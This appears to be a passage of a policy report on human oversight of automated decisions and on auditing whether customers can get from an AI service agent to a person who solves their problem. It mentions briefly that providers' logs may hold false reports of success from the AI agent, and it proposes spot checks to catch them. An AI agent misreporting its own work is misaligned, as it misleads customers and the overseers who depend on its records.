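Claims against a government can be harder still. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired navy welder had lost six months of disability payments after federal staff gave him outdated advice about how much he could earn. The US Supreme Court held that wrong advice can't oblige the government to pay benefits that Congress hasn't authorised. Someone misled by a federal agency's AI agent would probably face the same obstacle.

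### Whether reviewers defer to the machine

In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. He argued that the policies can make matters worse, because a human reviewer lends legitimacy to a flawed system and can take the blame for its mistakes. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that oversight works before adopting a system, and to submit their case to public scrutiny.

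Mitchell and colleagues give several reasons why reviewers defer to AI. People who see a machine's answer before forming their own tend to agree with it, an effect called anchoring. People who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues add that rules on oversight list what overseers should do but rarely address whether doing it is realistic.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a machine's errors. In an experiment published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested classifications that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent. A person reviewing an appeal has an advantage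 over these radiologists, because the applicant has usually explained what she thinks is wrong.

Other studies are more encouraging. In three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. The problem may therefore not be peculiar to machines, though this doesn't show that people resisted bad advice. At a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, a technical fault produced wrong risk scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even though nobody had told them about the fault. The staff had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records.

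In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were better than the AI at a task, the two together tended to do better than either alone. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse than the AI's alone. This is awkward for supporters of human review, because as AI improves, a reviewer could introduce more errors than they remove.

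The case for human review is strongest when the reviewer can get evidence that the software didn't have. Suppose 1,000 people appeal and the software wrongly refused 100 of them. A reviewer who sees only what the software saw reverses 30 of the wrong refusals but also 45 of the 900 correct ones, so the review makes more mistakes than it fixes. Another reviewer, who reads new payslips from the applicants, reverses 80 of the wrong refusals and only 18 of the correct ones.

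### What a reviewer needs

The person reviewing the housing applicant's case needs her explanation and documents, and ideally should form a view before seeing the software's answer. Colorado's August draft would bar the use of decision software to assist the review. The law's definition of such software leaves out tools that only summarise, organise or translate material for a person, so a reviewer could still use AI to translate a payslip.

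A reviewer also needs enough time, and the company has to leave them free to disagree. Under the draft, where feasible, the reviewer shouldn't have made the original decision or report to the person who did. The company would have to protect reviewers from retaliation. It would also have to record a written reason for each result and the times of each review, which would reveal any review that took only 1.2 seconds.

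Businesses have reasonable objections to the burden of human review. Lenders need time to hire and train reviewers and give them access to the evidence, and AFSA (2026), their trade association, asked for nine to twelve months after the final rules appear. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, argued that covering routine decisions as well as serious ones would leave less time for people who had suffered real harm. Reviewing every disputed $20 discount as thoroughly as an eviction would be a poor use of reviewers' time. The draft partly addresses this by weighing the harm and whether it can be undone against the cost of the review.

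The US Chamber of Commerce wants a lighter standard. Its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) argue that the law requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. That standard leaves out the duties to consider the evidence and not to default to the software's output. Without those duties, a reviewer could approve the software's decision without examining it.

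The October draft presumes that software influenced a decision whenever the decision-maker reviewed its output and reached a matching result. Crenshaw's better argument is that this presumption would also apply to a careful person who independently agrees with an accurate system. But the experiments on anchoring suggest that agreement is weak evidence of independence, and a company can rebut the presumption by showing that the person independently reviewed substantial information. Notes written before the person saw the software's answer would be good evidence of that.

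## How to test whether the fallback works

A broadband company can print a phone number on every bill, answer within the legal time limit and still leave the router customer owing $140. To find out how often such failures happen, an auditor has to follow requests from when a customer asks for a person until the company solves the problem or the customer gives up. Regulators and companies can do this with internal records. Consumer groups and newspapers can't see those records, but they can learn a great deal by having a team of callers make requests about real accounts and time the responses.

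### What to measure

Suppose 200 customers ask for a person in one day. Staff answer 150 of them, 40 hang up while waiting, and 10 leave messages that nobody returns. Staff solve the problem for 105 of the 150 they answer.

The share who reach a person is 150 / 200, or 75 percent, and the share solved by that person is 105 / 150, or 70 percent. Multiplying the two gives the chance that asking for a person leads to a solution:

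0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525, or 52.5 percent.

A company that published only the 70 percent would accurately describe the customers it answered but leave out the rest. The abandonment rate is 40 / 200, or 20 percent. The 10 unreturned messages need a separate count because more phone staff wouldn't get them answered if nobody is responsible for the inbox.

The auditor should count a case as solved only if the customer got the result she was entitled to, so in the router case they have to check the bill and the warehouse log.

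The time to reach a person should run from the customer's first request for one until a person replies. If 150 of 200 customers get through and 40 hang up, an average for the 150 leaves out the 40, some of whom may have waited longest. It's better to report the share of all 200 who reached someone within a stated limit. If staff answered 90 within three minutes and 140 within 15, the results are 45 and 70 percent.

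If the law sets a time limit, the test can use it. New York City's proposal calls for help in a "reasonable and timely manner", Sundaram reports, so an auditor would have to choose a specific limit. In California, according to PYMNTS, a company can try to connect a customer within 15 minutes or call back, so a tester who accepts a callback has to record whether it came.

The repeat contact rate is the share of customers who come back about the same problem within a set period, which should suit the problem. Someone locked out of her account will probably try again the same day. The router customer won't know that her credit is missing until the next bill, so a billing dispute needs at least 35 days.

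An auditor should also compare the outcomes of people who stayed with the agent and people who used the fallback, within each type of case. Overall success rates are misleading because staff get the harder cases. If the agent solves 90 percent of its requests and staff solve 70 percent of theirs, staff may still be much better at disputed returns. The auditor should also compare groups of customers within each type of case, and publish each group's success rate as well as the gap between them.

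### Logs, test contacts and people who gave up

The provider's logs cover far more contacts than any outside test could. They can show when a customer asked for a person, whether she joined a queue, and when somebody answered, but they won't include customers who never found the number or heard only a busy tone. They may also count a person who switches from chat to phone as two people, and they can contain false reports of success from the AI agent. Checking a random sample of "solved" cases against customers' accounts a month later would catch many of these false reports.

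Logs seldom record a customer's accent or disability, and there are good reasons not to collect this sensitive data about everyone. To compare groups, a provider can ask a sample of customers to volunteer the information, or use test contacts instead.

In a test contact, the auditor knows the facts of the case and the right outcome in advance. Trained callers can follow the whole path, including the identity check and the conversation with staff. But they know a person should be available, they don't have $140 at stake, and they are paid to wait. To imitate real customers' patience, the auditor can give each caller a maximum wait, drawn from how long real customers waited before hanging up.

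Simulated users cost little, so an auditor can run thousands of conversations and test many ways of asking for a person. They work well for testing the part of the path that software handles, but comparing accents requires real speakers. Any test call that reaches a clerk, whether from a simulated caller or a human tester, takes time that a real customer needs. At ten minutes each, 280 test calls would use about 47 hours of staff time. A national company would hardly notice this, but a small benefits office would, so it helps to spread the calls over several weeks.

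The third source is people who gave up. A provider can draw a random sample of abandoned contacts and ask each person, by letter or phone as well as by email, whether the problem was ever solved. Those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose the provider asks 400 people, 100 reply, and 60 of them still have the problem. If everyone who didn't reply has solved it, the unsolved share is 60 / 400, or 15 percent. If none of them has, it's 360 / 400, or 90 percent. If 320 people reply and the same proportion still have the problem, the range narrows to between 48 and 68 percent. Extra effort to get replies is therefore more useful than a larger sample.

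Following up on logged cases still misses people who never made contact. The broadband company could find some of them by comparing couriers' delivery records with its charges for unreturned equipment, then checking which of the wrongly charged customers got their money back. An outsider can look for them by asking libraries and advice centres or by collecting complaints. In October New York City opened an online portal, built by city staff in ten weeks, for complaints about hard-to-cancel subscriptions, according to Newsroom America. A similar form for failed customer service would reach people a company has lost track of.

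### Matched tests

To find out whether an accent affects the outcome, an auditor needs calls that differ only in accent. One of the best models is *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification* (1999), by Thomas Purnell, William Idsardi and John Baugh. Baugh called landlords in the San Francisco area about advertised apartments, using the same words in three dialects. In mostly white areas, landlords offered him far fewer appointments when he used African American or Chicano English than when he used standard American English.

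Few people can do that convincingly, so most tests will need many speakers from each group. They should all work from the same sheet of facts. For the router case, it would list the return date, courier, receipt number and the result the caller wants, along with rules for what to volunteer and how often to ask again. A word-for-word script would fail as soon as the agent asked something unexpected.

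The callers' accounts must also match. If one caller has been a customer for ten years and another opened her account last week, the company may treat them differently for reasons unrelated to accent. Each call should use a fresh account, or at least a fresh charge, because notes from the first call could help or hurt the second. The auditor should randomise which caller goes first and spread both groups' calls over the same hours. Whoever scores the results should see only the account record, without hearing the callers.

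To test language, a second translator should translate the facts back into the original language to check that the meaning is unchanged. To test disability, the auditor should hire people who have the disability and let them use their usual equipment, such as a screen reader or a speech device. An actor imitating severe dysarthria would not show how well the fallback works for people who have it. To test whether the type of case matters, the same callers can make two different requests, such as changing an address and disputing a charge based on an incorrect warehouse log.

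Callers should note the step at which each attempt failed. If the agent misheard a spelled-out name, the company needs a different identity check. If a clerk cut the caller off, the company needs to look at its staff. Auditors must follow the law on recording calls and shouldn't invent claims for benefits or emergencies. A regulator may be able to arrange test accounts that other auditors can't get.

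### How many calls are enough

If 300 randomly timed calls all reach a person, the true failure rate could still be above zero. With a failure rate of 1 percent, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5 percent.

If none of 300 test calls fails, an auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1 percent. For any test without failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of calls, so it would be about 5 percent after 60 calls. If 3 of the 300 calls fail, the limit rises to about 2.6 percent.

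This result applies only to the mix of callers in the test. Suppose 15 of the 300 have an accent that the agent handles badly. Even if all 15 reach a person, the true failure rate for callers with that accent could be as high as 18 percent. A large test of the general public can therefore miss failures in a group that most needs the fallback.

Comparing two groups takes more calls for each of them. The usual convention accepts a 5 percent risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and wants an 80 percent chance, called the power, of detecting one that does. With success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of calls per group is approximately

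n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.85 comes from the two conventions: (1.96 + 0.84)². For success rates of 95 and 85 percent,

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) / 0.01 ≈ 137.

A slightly more careful formula gives 141, so 140 is a sensible target. Smaller differences are much more expensive to detect.

| Success rates to tell apart | Calls per group |
|---|---|
| 95% and 75% | About 50 |
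| 95% and 85% | About 140 |
| 95% and 90% | About 430 |

If an auditor compares four groups with the standard one, a false alarm becomes more likely. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. A simple correction is to divide the 5 percent significance threshold by four, which raises the target from 140 to about 195 calls per group.

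The number of callers matters as much as the number of calls. If one man makes all 140 calls for his group, the test mostly measures how well the agent understands him. To account for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of calls per person and r measures how alike one person's results are. If r is 0.2 and each person makes ten calls, the multiplier is 2.8, so the group needs 392 calls from about 39 people. If each person makes only two calls, the group needs 168 calls from 84 people, though recruiting more people will often cost more than making more calls.

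Testing with matched pairs of callers can make the evidence easier to interpret. Suppose the two callers in each of 150 pairs present the same case, one in a standard accent and the other in a regional one. Both callers succeed in 130 pairs and both fail in 3. In 15 pairs only the standard speaker succeeds, and in 2 only the regional speaker does. If accent made no difference, the 17 pairs with different outcomes should split roughly evenly. A split at least as lopsided as 15 to 2 would occur by chance about once in 400 tests.

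### Records that rules require

New York City's proposed rule would make businesses compile some of these figures at least once a year. As Brinsa describes it, businesses would count interactions resolved without a single-step transfer to a human, and those with a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. Their records would also have to distinguish people who reached a person from those who only joined a queue or received an alternative, such as an email address.

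Each count can be used to check the other. If the first rises from 70 to 80 percent of interactions while the second rises from 8 to 15 percent, some of the additional "resolved" problems probably weren't resolved. But 72 hours is too short for a billing dispute like the router customer's. The results will also depend on who decides that an interaction was resolved.

The records could help the city decide where to look, and its consumer department could then make its own test calls. The department has more money and staff than before, according to WilmerHale.

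Spain's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025) requires companies to evaluate their customer service every year against the law's quality standards and keep documentation that the authorities can inspect. Smaller companies can evaluate theirs every two years if the number of requests they receive justifies it. Outside auditors accredited by Spain's national accreditation body check the evaluation system annually. Companies bear the burden of proving that they have complied. Financial companies are exempt from the evaluation and audit because they already have their own controls.

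Several of the standards make manipulation harder. A call doesn't count as answered unless the caller can explain why she is calling and ask for a person, so an instant recorded greeting doesn't end the measured waiting time. Companies can't end a call because the wait is long, or close a case because its deadline has passed. They must answer billing complaints within five days, unless their industry has different rules, and can't reply with a generic refusal.

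The law also forbids satisfaction surveys before the company has resolved the problem. This stops a company from collecting ratings while customers are still pleased with a promise to fix it. But customers whose cases stay open may never get a survey, so the results should be reported with the number of open cases.

The three-minute limit is imprecise because companies must meet it for 95 percent of calls "de media" (on average). A company might argue that only the average wait matters. If it answered 50 of 100 callers after half a minute and 45 after five and a half minutes, those 95 would have waited 2.9 minutes on average, but only half of all callers would have got an answer within three minutes.

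According to the preamble, the audit is meant to check that companies' published measurements are reliable and precise. That is useful, but precise figures can still mislead, as the US Social Security Administration's average wait did because it counted callbacks as zero wait. Spanish companies measure their service across the whole area where they operate, and a single national figure would hide poor service on the line for one language or region.

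### Sludge audits and test calls by public bodies

Cass Sunstein, the American legal scholar, proposed in *Sludge Audits* (2020) that institutions regularly measure the paperwork, waiting and other friction they impose, and remove what they can't justify. The government of New South Wales, in Australia, developed a method in which officials go through a service as a customer would and record the steps, the time and the points where people feel confused or anxious. The OECD's *Fixing Frictions* (2024) describes how other governments have tried such audits.

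A sludge audit counts customers' time as a cost. If the 200 people who asked for a person spent an average of 40 minutes, they lost 133 hours that day. At $20 an hour, that's nearly $2,700, which doesn't appear in the company's budget. The method is good at finding needless forms and misleading menus, but walking through a process a few times isn't enough to estimate how often it fails. A sludge audit therefore works best before a programme of test calls, to decide what the callers should try.

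The US agency that runs Medicare has used test callers who speak other languages to check private insurers' phone lines. A plan passes if an interpreter joins the call and the staff can answer questions within eight minutes. The results have counted towards the plan's star rating, which affects how much the government pays it. In 2024 the insurer UnitedHealthcare sued over a single test call that had lowered its ratings, and a federal court in Texas ordered the agency to recalculate them. The company's complaint was reasonable, because a public grade shouldn't depend on one disputed call. Auditors should decide what counts as a failure before they start testing, and keep evidence of each one.

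Regulators have begun to test chatbots too, though mainly for the quality of their answers. In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority gave four chatbots the views of fictional voters and asked which party suited them. More than half the time, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, even for voters whose views matched another party's. The authority could recognise a bad answer because it had built the profiles. An auditor could invent router disputes in the same way. However, no regulator seems to have published a test of how often people get from an AI agent to someone who can solve their problem.

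### How providers can game the measures

Suppose the broadband company hires contractors who answer within a minute but can't change an account. The share of customers who reach a person rises from 75 to 98 percent, and the average wait nearly disappears. But the share of those customers whose problem the person solves falls from 70 to 20 percent. The chance that a customer who asks for a person gets the problem solved therefore drops from 52.5 percent to 0.98 × 0.20, or 19.6 percent. Brinsa describes a company that does this as having "simply staffed the dead end". New York's proposed records wouldn't show this drop, because they stop when the customer reaches someone.

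Every measure has a weakness of this kind, so each needs a second one beside it.

| Measure | How to improve it without helping customers | What exposes this |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reach a person | Employ people with no authority | Share solved, checked on the account |
| Time to reach a person | Start the clock late, or count a callback as no wait | Test callers' own timings from the first request |
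| Share solved by that person | Close cases on a promise | Repeat contacts over a full billing period |
| Repeat contacts | Log each return as a new problem, or make returning harder | Follow-up with people who stopped trying |
| Abandonment | Hide the exit so that few people join the queue | Share of test callers who can find it |
| Gap between groups | Give the best-served group worse service | Each group's own success rate |

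A company can also game the test. If it recognises the auditors' phone numbers or newly opened accounts, it can route their calls to its best staff. Auditors can vary both, and a regulator can compare the test results with the logs for similar cases. If test callers wait two minutes and ordinary customers with the same problem wait nine, the difference needs an explanation.

Even honest managers can distort a service when they try to meet a target. A company judged only on how many people reach staff might transfer everyone, which would fill the queue with questions the AI agent could have answered. Measuring waiting times and the agent's success rate as well would reveal this.

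### A short audit checklist

1. Choose three or four common problems, including one in which the provider's own records are wrong, and write down the correct outcome of each.
2. Decide what counts as solved, how long a wait is acceptable and when a caller should give up.
3. Look for the exit on the website, in the app, by phone and on a printed bill, and note how many steps each takes.
4. Make 300 calls at random times, including Monday mornings and the last hour before closing.
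5. For each group you compare, plan at least 140 calls from many different speakers, with matched accounts and facts.
6. Time each call from the first request for a person, and record whether that person could act.
7. Check the account after the next bill, and contact the provider again if the problem is still there.
8. If you can get the logs, follow a random sample of people who gave up, and report how many didn't reply.
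9. Publish the number of attempts behind every percentage, with results for each group.
10. Repeat the test after the provider changes its AI model, its supplier or the size of its staff.
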